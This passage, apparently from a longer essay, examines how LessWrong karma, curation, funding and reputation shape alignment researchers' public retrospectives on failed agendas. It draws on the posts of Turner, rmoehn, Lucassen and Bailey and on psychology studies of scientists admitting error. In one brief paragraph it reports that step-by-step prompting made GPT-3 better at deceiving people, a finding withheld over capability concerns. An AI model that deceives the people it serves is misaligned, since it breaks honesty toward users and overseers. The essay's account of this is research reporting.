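LessWrong has no rule requiring Wentworth, or anyone else, to say what would persuade them to drop an agenda. Researchers who admit mistakes there are following informal norms about how to argue, and readers reward them with votes and comments. These rewards don't depend much on how well a researcher explains what was wrong with the agenda.

### Conceding the whole mistake at once

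In *The Importance of Saying “Oops”*, Yudkowsky argues that people who admit only small errors will make only small changes. He cites a history of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, whose executives treated each failure as a good idea that hadn't worked out, then looked for a way to hide it on the balance sheet. Yudkowsky had conceded as little as possible each time he faced a large mistake of his own, and thought he could have moved much faster by admitting all of it at once. A LessWrong *SEQ RERUN* post dates the essay to 5 August 2007, about a year before he published his long account of that mistake.

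One forum norm is to give up a failed idea completely, without rescuing part of it to save face. Yudkowsky lists phrases people use for such rescues, including "I was right in principle" and "It could have worked". An author who follows the norm can change direction freely, with nothing left to defend, and can also expect some respect on a forum whose members admire this ability. Yudkowsky sees a risk in that and warns readers not to become proud of admitting errors, since it is better to be right the first time.

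A more serious weakness is that, under this norm, a correct defence looks the same as a face-saving one. Christiano's review of RLHF would look suspicious by Yudkowsky's standard, because he stands by the work and concedes only limited harm, but he may well be right. Turner's statement that AUP is "pointless" for aligning AGI comes much closer to meeting that standard, but it may have gone too far, since two years later he suggested a use for the method.

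In the comments on the essay, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had ever seen a person recognize a large mistake too early. One commenter replied that people can also see a mistake where there isn't one. This matters for research agendas because they rarely fail as clearly as Enron did. A researcher who has made no progress for a year may have a bad agenda or a hard problem, and someone keen to say "oops" will tend to blame the agenda.

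Even a sincere admission can leave out the most useful part, which is what went wrong in the person's reasoning. An EA Forum user called violet hour observed that people find it much easier to admit that a belief was wrong than to admit that the reasoning behind it was faulty. Someone who predicts disaster may honestly hope to be wrong, but would usually prefer to be wrong in a way that leaves the original prediction looking reasonable. Taylor and Turner both went further than admitting a wrong belief. Taylor criticized the way she chose problems, and Turner admitted that he had kept proving theorems because it felt good. Their posts don't show how much the forum's ideals influenced these admissions.

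### Saying how confident you are

Many LessWrong posts open with an "epistemic status", a short note on how confident the author is and why. A researcher might write that they are sure of the mathematics but guessing about its relevance to real systems. According to the EA Forum's explainer *Epistemic status*, such a note can help readers decide how seriously to take the post and alert them to the author's biases.

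The note also protects the author. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel writes that she first used epistemic statuses as a hack to publish half-baked ideas she would otherwise have been uncomfortable sharing. Readers then praised her for it, which she found hilarious. She still thinks the practice is honest and useful. This protection probably helps researchers who review a failed agenda, because they can publish a tentative diagnosis before they are certain of it.

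But a vague epistemic status note makes it harder to hold an author to a claim. *feature idea epistemic status*, a LessWrong proposal, complains that the notes were supposed to use standard wording so that readers could compare authors' confidence, and that authors now use them to show off their wit. Its author ignores most of the notes and wants the forum to add a standard field. Without numbers, readers can't check afterwards whether an author's confidence was justified, so Wentworth's 40 percent forecast and Turner's 60 percent forecast are more informative than any general disclaimer.

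Turner's *Looking back on my alignment PhD* has no epistemic status, but he dates his realizations, which is more informative than a general statement of confidence. He says he discovered four of his six main mistakes in spring 2022, only a few months before he published the post on 1 July, and that he isn't sure he has fixed one of them. Readers can see from the dates that these judgements were new and might change, and that several of them followed his meeting with Quintin Pope.

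### Calling the practice prosocial

LessWrong's *Postmortems & Retrospectives* page encourages authors to review past decisions to improve their own reasoning, and to publish the review so that others can learn from it. It says that thinking about one's mistakes can be painful but is how people grow. It also calls publication "prosocial", which tells authors that other users will see the admission as a contribution rather than an embarrassment. Tagging a post also makes it easier to find years later.

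The first of these reasons doesn't require publication, because a researcher can learn just as much from a frank review without posting it. Only the second is a reason to post, and the benefit goes mainly to readers. A post can also fit the tag text without including the details readers would most need, such as which step of a proof failed. Taylor's post fits it but doesn't explain why the grain-of-truth approach reached a dead end.

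### Votes on the seven retrospectives

Karma is a more tangible reward because it gives the author's future votes more weight. The table shows the scores of the seven individual retrospectives in LessWrong's tag list in May 2026.

| Author | Published | What the title is about | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | June 2017 | A research agenda | 28 |
| Steiner | February 2019 | A research problem | 40 |
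| rmoehn | March 2020 | Leaving the field | 152 |
| Turner | July 2022 | A doctorate | 334 |
| Bailey | December 2022 | A training grant | 83 |
| Altair | January 2023 | A first year in the field | 62 |
| Lucassen | January 2025 | The time since leaving MIRI | 68 |

The seven posts have a median score of 68, and roughly half of all posts in the tag score above 50. So readers reward these posts about as much as other retrospectives, or slightly more. Turner's post received more than two-fifths of the seven posts' combined score, and only a handful of posts in the tag score higher.

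Forum growth explains little of Turner's lead. Bailey and Altair published within about six months of him, when the forum can't have been very different in size, and each received at most a quarter of his score. Forum size may explain more about Taylor's score, because her post probably first appeared on the much smaller Agent Foundations Forum, where few LessWrong readers would have seen it when it was new. The post-mortem of the start-up Arbital appeared on LessWrong only seven months later, in January 2018, and has 231 points and 110 comments.

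An author's fame clearly helps a post's score. Yudkowsky's 2015 preface to his collected essays, which reviews his mistakes in writing them, has the highest score in the tag, at 893 points. Turner's posts also score well whatever they contain. His April Fools' joke about shard theory earned 170 points, more than any of the other six retrospectives, and his link to the negative result on steering Gemini earned 104. Judging by these scores, he would have received perhaps a third to a half of his 334 points for almost anything he posted. But rmoehn, a much less prominent author, still received 152 points two years before Turner, when the forum was probably smaller.

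The two posts with a research subject in their titles scored lowest, below all five posts about a period in someone's life or the end of one. Age may partly explain this, since the two technical posts are also the oldest, though Steiner's is only a year older than rmoehn's. Technical subjects don't always do badly. Garrabrant's history of logical induction has 103 points, but that research succeeded. The most likely explanation is that many more readers can judge and use advice about working life than can judge an argument about learning theory. If so, karma gives researchers much more reason to write about themselves than to explain what went wrong in the mathematics.

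Karma also measures approval better than it measures quality. One EA Forum user examined 20 randomly chosen high-karma posts there and guessed that about 30 percent of such posts have significant problems in their reasoning, with a 90 percent range of 10 to 50 percent. This is one person's judgement of a small sample on a neighbouring forum, but it is consistent with most voters having no time to check an argument. The LessWrong team nevertheless spent a whole quarter optimizing for karma, and a 2019 post in the same tag explains why.

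### Curation

Moderators can also reward a post by curating it. They curated Turner's, and it became an episode of the LessWrong Curated Podcast. Some of the post's 334 points must come from people who read it only because a moderator had recommended it, so the score and the curation are not independent signs of its quality.

In the notice, the moderator said Turner's work on alignment had been an inspiration over the years and called the post "a great retrospective", but didn't discuss whether he was right about AUP or power-seeking. Moderators have to choose posts that will interest thousands of people, so it is reasonable for them to look for general lessons. But a careful technical post-mortem that only thirty people can follow has little chance of being chosen. LessWrong users also review older posts once a year, though the tag list shows no such review of Turner's post.

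### What peers say in reply

Critical comments could make up for the weaknesses of karma, since a peer can point out an error that voters missed. Commenters ask the author to defend the diagnosis, which may lead to a better one. In an exchange about power-seeking, for example, Krakovna disagreed with Turner's verdict and gave reasons he hadn't considered.

Most of the six retrospectives drew few comments. Turner's has 67, about two-thirds of the total, while rmoehn's has 19, Altair's 10, Bailey's 4, Steiner's 2 and Lucassen's none. Lucassen's still earned 68 points, but without comments, readers can't tell whether the voters agreed with it or merely liked it.

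The comments under Turner's post also include several new admissions. In the most interesting one, a commenter said he felt "kind of bad" about his part in one of Turner's mistakes, which was trying to match the knowledge of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Shlegeris. The commenter was almost certainly Shlegeris, since he quoted Turner's passage about this and compared his own knowledge of science with Christiano's. Shlegeris was then chief technology officer of Redwood Research, an independent alignment organization. Three weeks earlier, the podcast Clearer Thinking (2022) had released an interview with him that covered how to enjoy being wrong.

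The commenter loved studying science and finding analogies between it and his research. But he guessed that an hour spent on applied mathematics or computer science would have been more useful to him, and admitted that he had chosen science largely because it was exciting and cool. He didn't want people with no interest in science to feel pushed into studying random parts of it for fear of being judged. He had meant to write about this for some time, and Turner's post gave him a reason to.

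This is clear evidence that one admission can prompt another. It also gave readers a perspective Turner couldn't. He had assumed he needed to catch up with people like the commenter, who now said he had learned much of this material as a hobby. But the second admission was fairly easy to make, because it concerned study habits and didn't require the commenter to call any of his own research a mistake.

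Pope, who had given Turner his new idea, similarly admitted that he had only recently understood that respected alignment researchers can be wrong in large and obvious ways. He described two bad habits that come from not wanting to offend them: assuming they must be right, and inventing a complicated version of a simple mistake so that pointing it out seems less insulting. Both habits would also weaken comments on a retrospective by a well-known author. Another reader wrote that Turner's section on social pressure had encouraged them to be bolder, and that they had written up some ideas that same day.

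Little of the discussion was about Turner's research. One of the longest exchanges concerned a short passage in which he said he had been wrong to see his life as a story. A commenter thought people might be unable to do without such stories, and imagined Turner writing another retrospective in five years to say he had only hidden his story from himself. Others then argued at length about how the brain builds models. The exchange is good, but a reader wondering whether AUP deserved more work would have learned more from three or four short replies elsewhere on the page.

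### Praise and the fear of criticism

Turner's post is the most successful example of the forum rewarding an admission, and part of his admission was that the forum's rewards had harmed him. When he started in alignment, he decided to earn respect first, because he trusted other people's feedback more than his own taste. This led him to worry about upvotes and to fear that a commenter would find a careless detail in one of his posts and "tear everything down." So he tended to keep a promising idea to himself until he had worked out every part of it. He now calls this "Cowardice and social anxiety, dressed up as prudence and skepticism."

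The same votes and comments that reward an honest retrospective had therefore made Turner less honest for several years. While a researcher is working on an agenda, critics threaten its standing and give the researcher a reason to defend it, but once the researcher has given it up, the same readers reward candour. These incentives could produce excellent retrospectives and still delay them.

One of the first replies to Turner's post congratulated him on making progress and on acquiring more "dignity", a word that LessWrong users had begun to use for behaviour that improves humanity's chances of survival. The reply was evidently by Yudkowsky, since Turner thanked its author for a work of fiction that had helped him notice his mistakes. Yudkowsky was thus praising Turner for confessing that he wanted to be like him. Another commenter said that the remark gave off a strong "cult vibe". If, as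 Turner theorised, praise strengthens whatever motives led to it, the reply risked strengthening his wish to be like Yudkowsky. It may not have had that effect, because by the end of the year he had tired of arguing on LessWrong and turned to experiments.

### Admissions that critics have to ask for

Some users think the forum lets researchers avoid the question of whether they were wrong. In one long discussion, a user complained that people rarely bet or make numerical predictions about the danger from AI, and that words like "pre-paradigmatic" and "deconfusion" protect alignment theories from falsification. If a theory only makes predictions about extremely powerful AI, its author will have no failed predictions to admit until such AI exists.

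Another user agreed and gave an example. A 2019 blog post by Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov had described household robots that do damage because nobody told them what to leave alone, which is much the same problem AUP addressed. The user thought that if someone soon built a robot that cleaned a room well, broke nothing and let its owner switch it off, researchers should say openly that a substantial part of the problem had turned out to be solvable. He expected many of them to claim instead that they had never considered it the hard part.

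This accusation produced some of the most specific admissions on the forum. Christiano listed what he had believed about alignment between 2014 and 2020, linked to his old writing and invited readers to look for quotations that contradicted his account. He said he had overestimated how heavily companies would rely on reinforcement learning over long tasks. Shah wrote that when he joined the field in late 2017, he saw the problem as constructing a utility function for an AI to optimize, a view he called "clearly wrong" in hindsight. The user who made the accusation then conceded that he might have been unfair to researchers who never held the standard view.

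A third researcher disputed the history. He linked to an old exchange in which someone had warned that methods for stopping today's systems from breaking vases might fail badly for very intelligent ones. The accuser replied that this was a warning about methods that don't scale, not evidence that people had thought the household problem was easy. They could have this argument only because the original posts were still online. Public writing makes it harder for researchers to forget what they used to believe, although people can still disagree about what an old post meant.

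Christiano's admission also shows a risk of conceding quickly. About a year later, a commenter asked him whether he had really been so wrong, now that companies were training "reasoning models", which depend heavily on reinforcement learning. His original expectation had started to look better than his retraction. The retraction was reasonable given the evidence he had at the time, but a reader who saw only the admission would have learned the wrong lesson about reinforcement learning.

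Christiano and Shah made their admissions in comments rather than posts. Comments don't appear in the tag list, so readers who use the tag to find out how alignment researchers have changed their minds will miss these admissions.

### Does a new agenda make a confession more popular?

Turner gave up on AUP and promoted Pope's new idea in the same post. The post may have scored highly because readers reward admitting a mistake most when the author also offers a replacement. Being candid about old work might make an author more believable about the new work. The replacement would also give readers something to be hopeful about, whereas a post that only closes an agenda leaves them with one fewer option.

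A comparison of Turner with Taylor fits this explanation. Taylor offered no new agenda and had come to doubt whether to organize her work around agendas at all. Turner's negative result on Gemini also came without a new agenda, and it scored less than a third as much as his retrospective. But both comparisons are weak, because Taylor wrote five years earlier and probably for a different site, and the Gemini post is a one-minute summary that links to Turner's own website.

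The post by rmoehn is evidence against this explanation. Judging by its title, rmoehn was leaving the field and had no new agenda to offer, yet the post has the second-highest score of the seven. The comments under Turner's post don't support the explanation either. Turner described Pope's idea in a few paragraphs, without yet calling it shard theory, and linked to a fuller account in a footnote. One commenter liked Pope's question about why people don't wirehead themselves, but most wrote about deference, study habits and life stories. The curation notice didn't mention the new idea.

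A new agenda may matter more to the writer than to the readers. Turner says he faced his doubts about older approaches only once he had Pope's idea, and Yudkowsky had a new plan when he published his mistakes in 2008. If researchers usually wait until they have a new agenda, many published admissions will come with one even if readers give no extra credit for it. A new agenda is evidently not necessary, since Taylor published without one.

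Someone could test the two explanations by recording which retrospectives introduce a new agenda, without looking at the scores, and then comparing each post's score with those of the same author's other posts from that year. This would require many more retrospectives under the tag. Turner's is the only clear case so far that both admits a mistake and introduces a new agenda, and its score also reflects his reputation, the moderators' recommendation and the broad appeal of his advice.

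## Who can afford to write one

LessWrong readers can reward a candid author with karma and praise, but they don't pay the author's salary. A researcher who explains publicly why two years of work failed still has to persuade a funder or employer to pay for the next two.

An agenda retrospective mostly benefits its readers, while nearly all the drawbacks fall on its author. Writing it takes time away from new research, and a funder who reads it may think less of the person asking for money.

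In an invented example, a retrospective takes two weeks to write and saves twenty readers a week each. The field gains 18 weeks overall, but the author loses two. If publishing also lowers the author's chance of another year's grant by ten percentage points, the author's expected loss rises to about seven weeks. Someone with a permanent job loses only the two weeks. If this reasoning is right, we would expect most retrospectives to come from people whose future income is already secure.

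### Where the authors stood

| Author | Published | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2008 | Co-founder of MIRI |
| Jessica Taylor | June 2017 | Researcher at MIRI |
| rmoehn | March 2020 | Leaving the field after two funds rejected him |
| Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano | 2020 | Employed at OpenAI |
| John Wentworth | Yearly since 2021 | Independent researcher |
| Alex Turner | July 2022 | Finishing a doctorate |
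| Jay Bailey | December 2022 | On a grant, with a place on a research programme to follow |
| Paul Christiano | January 2023 | Two years out of OpenAI, where he had done the work |
| Jay Bailey | Late 2023 | About to start a government job |
| Alex Turner | October 2024 (reflections on his website) and January 2025 (Gemini result) | Research scientist at Google DeepMind |
| James Lucassen | January 2025 | Employed at a research institute |

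The table mostly fits the prediction. Only rmoehn had just lost his funding with nothing to replace it, and he was giving up on alignment research anyway. Taylor probably took more risk than the other employees, because MIRI had promoted her agenda to its supporters a few months before she explained why she had stopped working on it.

Wentworth's case is different because he is still pursuing the plan he reviews. When he admits a setback, he also explains why the work deserves another year, so candour may help him with funders unless he concludes that the plan is hopeless.

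Bailey, Lucassen and rmoehn are much less well known than the other authors, and all three had to look for money or work during the period they describe. Their posts contain most of the available detail about what that was like.

### rmoehn: four years and two rejections

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), rmoehn describes his four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and had a bachelor's degree in computer science. In 2016 he became a research student at the local university, where he experimented with interrupting reinforcement learning systems. He also spent a lot of time applying for jobs and internships at alignment organizations. Later he supported himself with part-time work and started one programming project mainly to persuade BERI, a charity, to hire him. The research organization Ought didn't hire him either, but he improved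 one of its programs anyway.

Christiano then funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn had settled on $5,000 a month, which comes to $45,000 over nine months. He thought this sounded like a lot to a student and very little to a software developer, especially since he had to pay for his own social insurance and save for periods without work. He defined 23 possible projects and chose one, related to Christiano's amplification proposal, about what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. He had to learn the basics of machine learning for the third time before he could run experiments.

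His results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to continue. He applied to the EA Foundation Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on risks from advanced AI, and both rejected him. AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research projects, accepted him for its 2020 camp in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself while it ran.

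rmoehn blames nobody else. He writes that he lacked the mathematics and research skills that the work required, and that he hadn't built relationships with people who could have vouched for him. Living far from the main research centres made this harder, and he didn't want to move for family reasons. He had also wasted time, a problem he brought under control only at the start of 2020, when it was too late to help.

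His diagnosis changed after he published it. Two weeks later he added that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 studying machine learning. In December he partly took this back, writing that starting with projects was perhaps fine, but that he should have stayed in one area so that each project built on the last. He also wondered whether he should have worked on programming languages, which already interested him, instead of the subject that seemed most relevant to alignment. These dated additions show how provisional his first explanation was. He risked little by adding them, since he no longer had a grant application to protect.

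A commenter on LessWrong agreed that aiming for immediate results had been a mistake, and suggested that working for a year or two as a machine-learning engineer outside the field would have been good preparation. rmoehn replied that he had considered something similar after leaving, but took a software job as soon as he could because of the pandemic and his dislike of financial risk.

He says almost nothing about whether his research question was good or what his experiments found. His post is a frank review of a career attempt, but it doesn't meet the conditions for an agenda retrospective because it doesn't judge an agenda.

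He kept ties to the field after leaving. He coordinated applications for a later AI Safety Camp in the winter of 2020–21. His LessWrong user page also lists a post for Ashgro, a charity that handles accounting and grants for AI safety projects, so he seems to have returned in a supporting role.

### Lucassen: stuck after MIRI

James Lucassen's retrospective (2025) starts in September 2023, when his full-time contract for a project at MIRI ended. MIRI's researchers had told him that their work was hard and unpleasant, but that no one else's had any chance of making AI safe. After a year there, he agreed that the work was hard and unpleasant but wasn't convinced that everyone else's was hopeless. He decided to find out by reading, writing and talking to people, and set himself a deadline at the end of the month to stop and reconsider.

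At the deadline he still didn't know what to do, so he carried on without setting a new one. Over the next two months his productivity slowly collapsed. He avoided people because he was embarrassed by his lack of progress, and he came to dread sitting down at his desk. He got out of this slump by giving up on the question for the time being and applying for whatever practical machine learning training he could find.

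He concludes from this that, after some amount of effort, a person may decide that a view other people find convincing is nonsense or deliberately obscure. Otherwise they can only accept it or investigate it forever. He still considers it good practice to be able to explain a view as well as its supporters can before rejecting it. His argument is relevant to anyone leaving an agenda whose defenders say that critics haven't understood it.

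In January 2024 Lucassen went to London for ARENA, a training course in machine-learning engineering. Explaining his half-formed ideas to other participants helped him more than his months alone had. A researcher from Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent a weekend helping him build a first version of an experiment. He now had an empirical way to investigate whether he should do MIRI's kind of research.

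He continued the project through SPAR, a programme that matches mentors with part-time researchers, and took on four people. He says he managed them badly. He avoided thinking about questions that might have forced him to abandon a large part of the work, so the team kept relying on outdated assumptions for too long. SPAR made it harder to change course because it expected him to follow a three-month plan, and he felt he had to use everyone's work in the final write-up. He thinks this rigidity was probably justified because SPAR has to protect participants and show results. But it is a small example of how an institution can unintentionally discourage people from admitting that a project is going the wrong way.

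The post contains one technical lesson. Lucassen wanted a single number to describe how a language model plans, but the results depended so much on the prompt's wording that he found such numbers hard to trust. He thinks it is much easier to show that a model can do something at all, or can do it at least to some degree. He leaves the rest of the findings to a separate post, so his retrospective is a borderline case of reviewing an agenda.

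Lucassen already had a job when he wrote the post, at the Software Engineering Institute, a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that gets most of its money from the US Department of Defense. He hadn't written it for any particular audience, and he put it on LessWrong only after three people who had read it elsewhere told him they liked it. His profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, now lists him on the technical staff of Redwood Research.

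### Bailey's two reports

Jay Bailey had worked as a software engineer for three and a half years when the Long-Term Future Fund gave him a grant to study alignment full-time. He is unusually open about the finances in *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant*. After agonizing for days over how much to ask for, he gave the fund three figures, equal to 50, 75 and 100 percent of what he earned as a contractor. It offered him 75 percent, plus money for tutoring and computing. He published the full application, including the amounts, so that other applicants wouldn't have to agonize as he had.

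The report is mostly positive. Bailey had studied linear algebra and probability, reproduced several reinforcement learning algorithms and built a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. He had also won a place on MATS (then called SERI MATS), with two months in Berkeley under the researcher Owain Evans. He admitted to working about 20 hours a week instead of the 25 he had planned.

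He was still on good terms with the fund and wanted to stay that way. He owed it another six to eight weeks of work, because he didn't want to be paid twice for time he had spent on the programme. If he failed to find a job, he planned to apply for another round of funding. He therefore had good reasons to publish a success story, though that doesn't make the report dishonest.

A year later Bailey published a much harsher account, *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. He now thought he should have aimed to do good research on a particular subject rather than to get a place on the programme. He had applied to mentors who seemed likely to take him. In Berkeley he spent much of his time improving his mathematics, which he would never do as well as people with degrees in it, and he got little research done.

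He then decided to work on interpretability. In a two-week trial project, his teammate did most of the work and suggested that they finish separately. Bailey gave up after a couple of days on his own. He concluded that he wasn't suited to this kind of research, but he had already accepted six months of funding to do it. In the end he did engineering tasks for his collaborator, Joseph Bloom, which left Bloom more time for research.

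Bailey writes that other people in interpretability would "be a better use of an organisation's money than me." Few applicants would want a funder to read that about them. When he wrote this, he was about to join the British government's taskforce on AI safety to test language models, and he thought his skills suited that work much better. MATS's page *Jay Bailey* now lists him at a different organization, Arcadia Impact.

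The two reports are the closest thing available to a natural experiment, because the same person reviewed himself twice and the more damaging review came after he had found a job. But he also had more mistakes to report by then, so the difference doesn't show that he held anything back the first time. The delay still mattered, because a funder considering similar applications in the summer of 2023 could have used his conclusion about interpretability months before he published it.

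Like rmoehn, Bailey mostly reviews his own choices and abilities, and doesn't argue that interpretability was a bad agenda. Excluding these two posts leaves at most five of the seven individual retrospectives in LessWrong's tag. Most people in weak positions have never led an agenda, so they can't review one from the inside. This is probably another reason, besides lack of money, that they write about their careers instead.

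All three authors describe modest rewards. Bailey wrote his first report because at least three people had asked him about his grant. A donor who read the EA Forum copy thanked him for showing what donations had paid for. rmoehn's post became his most popular on LessWrong. None mentions a funder offering money because of what they had admitted.

### Funders, employers and secrecy

Most applicants for a second grant have to argue that they deserve more money, which makes it awkward to explain that the first grant went badly. rmoehn's renewal depended on whether his results persuaded Christiano, and Bailey would have had to submit a new application. Neither author describes a funder asking what had gone wrong or promising that an honest answer wouldn't count against them. A funder could change this cheaply by asking every grantee for a short account of failures and paying for the time spent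 writing it.

rmoehn thought the two funds rejected him partly because nobody they trusted could tell them he had potential. That makes some admissions more dangerous than others. A grantee can blame a failed method and propose a better one, but a statement like Bailey's about his own suitability goes directly to the question a funder is trying to answer.

Relationships matter to small donors too. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and donor, writes in *ricraz's Shortform* that some of his donations went to people with whom he has his most productive research discussions. He also says there that he would now give one past grantee, Apart Research, much less, perhaps $50,000, and wouldn't pay for a public debate he had funded. A donor can say this more easily than a grantee can, because the donor isn't asking anyone for money.

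Employers may act on what researchers publish. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo says that an organization called Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations and withdrew the offer after he had signed it. Its leaders worried that his public political opinions would make it harder to hire other people. Ngo's case did not involve admitting a research error, but it shows that an established alignment researcher can lose a job over public writing, even when the people hiring already know him and want to work with him.

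Confidentiality also limits what a retrospective can contain. Lucassen can say almost nothing about his work at the Software Engineering Institute, which he describes as "another job" with confidentiality restrictions. He therefore writes a lot about how he felt after leaving MIRI but doesn't say whether his project there succeeded.

Bailey faced a more informal restriction in Berkeley. He and another participant found that asking GPT-3 to reason step by step made it better at deceiving people, and they wrote this up within two days. Evans asked them not to publish because the result might help people build more capable systems. Bailey disagreed about the danger but accepted the decision. He described the finding only a year later, after Apollo Research had made an improved version public.

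Researchers at AI companies can still be candid about some failures. Barnes and Christiano described their problem with debate while they were at OpenAI, and Turner reported a negative result on Gemini while at Google DeepMind. Both cases concerned technical methods, though. A company that checks its researchers' posts before publication, or forbids former employees to criticize it, would have much more reason to stop a review that blamed its managers or strategy, and readers might never know the review had existed.

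### Scientists who stop believing their own findings

Psychologists have studied the same incentives in larger samples. In 2016 Dana Carney published a statement that she no longer believed in "power poses", an effect she had helped make famous, and gave new details of how she had done the research. Her statement inspired Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues to invite other psychologists to do the same, as they report in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021). They accepted a statement only if its author had lost confidence in the main result of a published study because of problems with its theory or method, and took responsibility for the errors.

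They received 13 statements. In one, Christopher Chabris withdrew his support for a 1992 finding that chess masters recognize positions better with the right half of the brain. He and his co-author had analysed data from 16 masters in many ways and reported the most favourable result. Readers could hardly have discovered this from the original paper.

Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously. About 44 percent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and roughly 12 percent had a case that would have met the project's strict conditions. That is about 38 people, nearly three times the number of statements the project received. Only 17 percent of the cases in which a scientist had lost confidence were public in any form.

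| Reason for not making it public | Share of respondents with an undisclosed case |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Fear of hurting co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worry about how others would see it | 24% |

Fear for one's reputation comes last in the list, although some people who feel it may say instead that they weren't sure enough. LessWrong deals with several of the other reasons fairly well by giving researchers a place to publish, examples to copy, and a convention for saying they aren't certain. It can do less about co-authors, which may be why Taylor took care to say she spoke only for herself.

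The survey used volunteers who found it through social media and mailing lists, so its percentages may not apply even to psychology. Researchers who worry about errors were probably more likely to respond.

Everyone who contributed a statement to the project became a co-author of the journal article, so admitting a mistake gave them a new publication. LessWrong doesn't offer that. Alignment researchers could try the same thing by collecting short reviews of failed agendas in one paper. The credit would matter most to junior researchers, who have few publications.

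### What happens to a scientist who admits being wrong

The best evidence on reputation comes from experiments with imaginary cases. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists, 94 of them tenured, to imagine that another laboratory had failed to reproduce a finding, either their own or someone else's. In the imagined case, the scientist who had reported the finding then either wrote online that they seemed to have been wrong or insisted that the effect was probably real.

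Participants answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation, such as whether people would be suspicious of the scientist's other work. The answers ran from 1 to 5, and higher averages mean more reputational damage.

| Whose finding failed | Scientist admitted being wrong | Scientist didn't admit it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| The participant's own | 2.85 | 2.90 |

People thought modestly better of another scientist who admitted a mistake, but they expected an admission to make almost no difference to their own reputation. They also expected a failed replication to damage their own reputation much more than they reported it damaging other people's.

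Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the harm, which may be right, but their questions don't quite establish it. Participants who imagined their own failure predicted what other scientists would think, while the rest said what they themselves would think. Most people like to believe they are fairer than their colleagues. If the second group did too, their answers were too generous, and the first group's fears were more accurate than they look.

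Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate a scientist who had published an interesting result, then rate the scientist again after various events. In one version, the scientist repeated the study, failed to get the same result and published the failure. Ratings of the scientist's ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of their ethics by 0.44. When the scientist dismissed the failure instead, ability ratings fell by 0.34 and ethics ratings by 0.29.

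Publishing a failed replication of one's own work is the closest match to an agenda retrospective, because in both cases the author reveals a failure that nobody else has found. In Fetterman and Sassenberg's scenario, the failure is already public, so the scientist only has to decide whether to admit it. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* argues that scientists may be right to worry about a failed replication. Ebersole and his co-authors found that people think less of a scientist when another team fails to reproduce their result, especially if the scientist attacks the replication.

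The public judged the scientist most harshly for publishing the first result and moving on without checking it, and rated the scientist's ability half a standard deviation lower. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave otherwise similar answers but were more forgiving of this. This matters for alignment because an author who doesn't want to write a retrospective can usually start a new project instead. If alignment researchers are as tolerant as the psychologists, staying silent does little harm to the author's reputation.

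Ebersole and colleagues also compared a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. The researchers they surveyed considered the first a better and more ethical scientist, but thought by wide margins that the second was more likely to get a job and keep it. A retrospective could therefore improve its author's reputation without helping their career.

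### A field with few funders

Psychologists have many universities to apply to, and a failed study is usually one of many they have run. Participants in Fetterman and Sassenberg's experiment had published an average of 23 papers. An alignment researcher may have spent three years on a single agenda, so admitting that it failed can leave little else to show a funder. An agenda's failure is also harder to prove than a study's, which gives readers more room to suspect that the author wasn't good enough.

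Admitting a failure is also riskier for researchers with fewer possible funders. Suppose each funder independently has a 50 percent chance of saying yes, and an admission lowers that to 40 percent. An applicant with ten possible funders would still get money more than 99 percent of the time. With two funders, the chance that both say no rises from 25 to 36 percent. Funders may also talk to each other and rely on the same advisers, which would make the applicant's position worse.

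If funders like candour, writing a review could help the author. By the same arithmetic, raising each funder's chance of saying yes to 60 percent would cut the risk of two rejections to 16 percent. Researchers can't learn from survey averages which case applies to them, because the outcome depends on the views of a few people. A funder who wants honest reviews should therefore say so publicly, so that applicants don't have to guess.

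In such a small field, the same people also have several roles. Christiano reviewed his own research and funded rmoehn's. Barnes, his co-author on debate, offered a place to Bailey, who then chose Evans. Before Resolution offered Ngo the job, the people he talked to included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on debate at OpenAI. A researcher who criticizes an agenda may be criticizing a future employer's work. But unlike the strangers in the survey experiments, these people can judge a retrospective on its technical merits and may know how difficult the problem was.

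### People who left without writing

The table of positions includes only people who published. It omits anyone who ran out of money, took another job and said nothing, and anyone who quietly moved to a new agenda. If alignment researchers disclosed as rarely as the scientists in Rohrer and colleagues' survey, there would be about five private losses of confidence for every public one. The ratio might be lower because of the forum's norms, or higher because researchers depend on a few funders.

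The missing cases may also make admitting mistakes look safer than it is. Among those who published, Bailey and Lucassen both found good jobs, and even rmoehn later helped the field again. People who lost a job because of their candour have little reason to write a second post saying so. Bailey had planned to leave the field if he couldn't find a job and twice failed to get funding. If he had left, he might never have written his second report.

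A researcher could estimate how many people are missing by starting from grants instead of posts. Bailey says the Long-Term Future Fund publishes its grants, though with delays. The researcher could take every alignment grant from one year, find out what each recipient did next, and count how many changed direction and explained why in public. Comparing recipients who found another job with those who didn't would show whether financial security makes people more likely to write.

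## Whether organizations publish the same kind of review

An organization can admit that a research direction failed more easily than most grantees can, because it has other projects to point to and the admission doesn't reflect on just one person. But it could also lose donors and job applicants, and it can usually drop a line of work without telling anyone outside.

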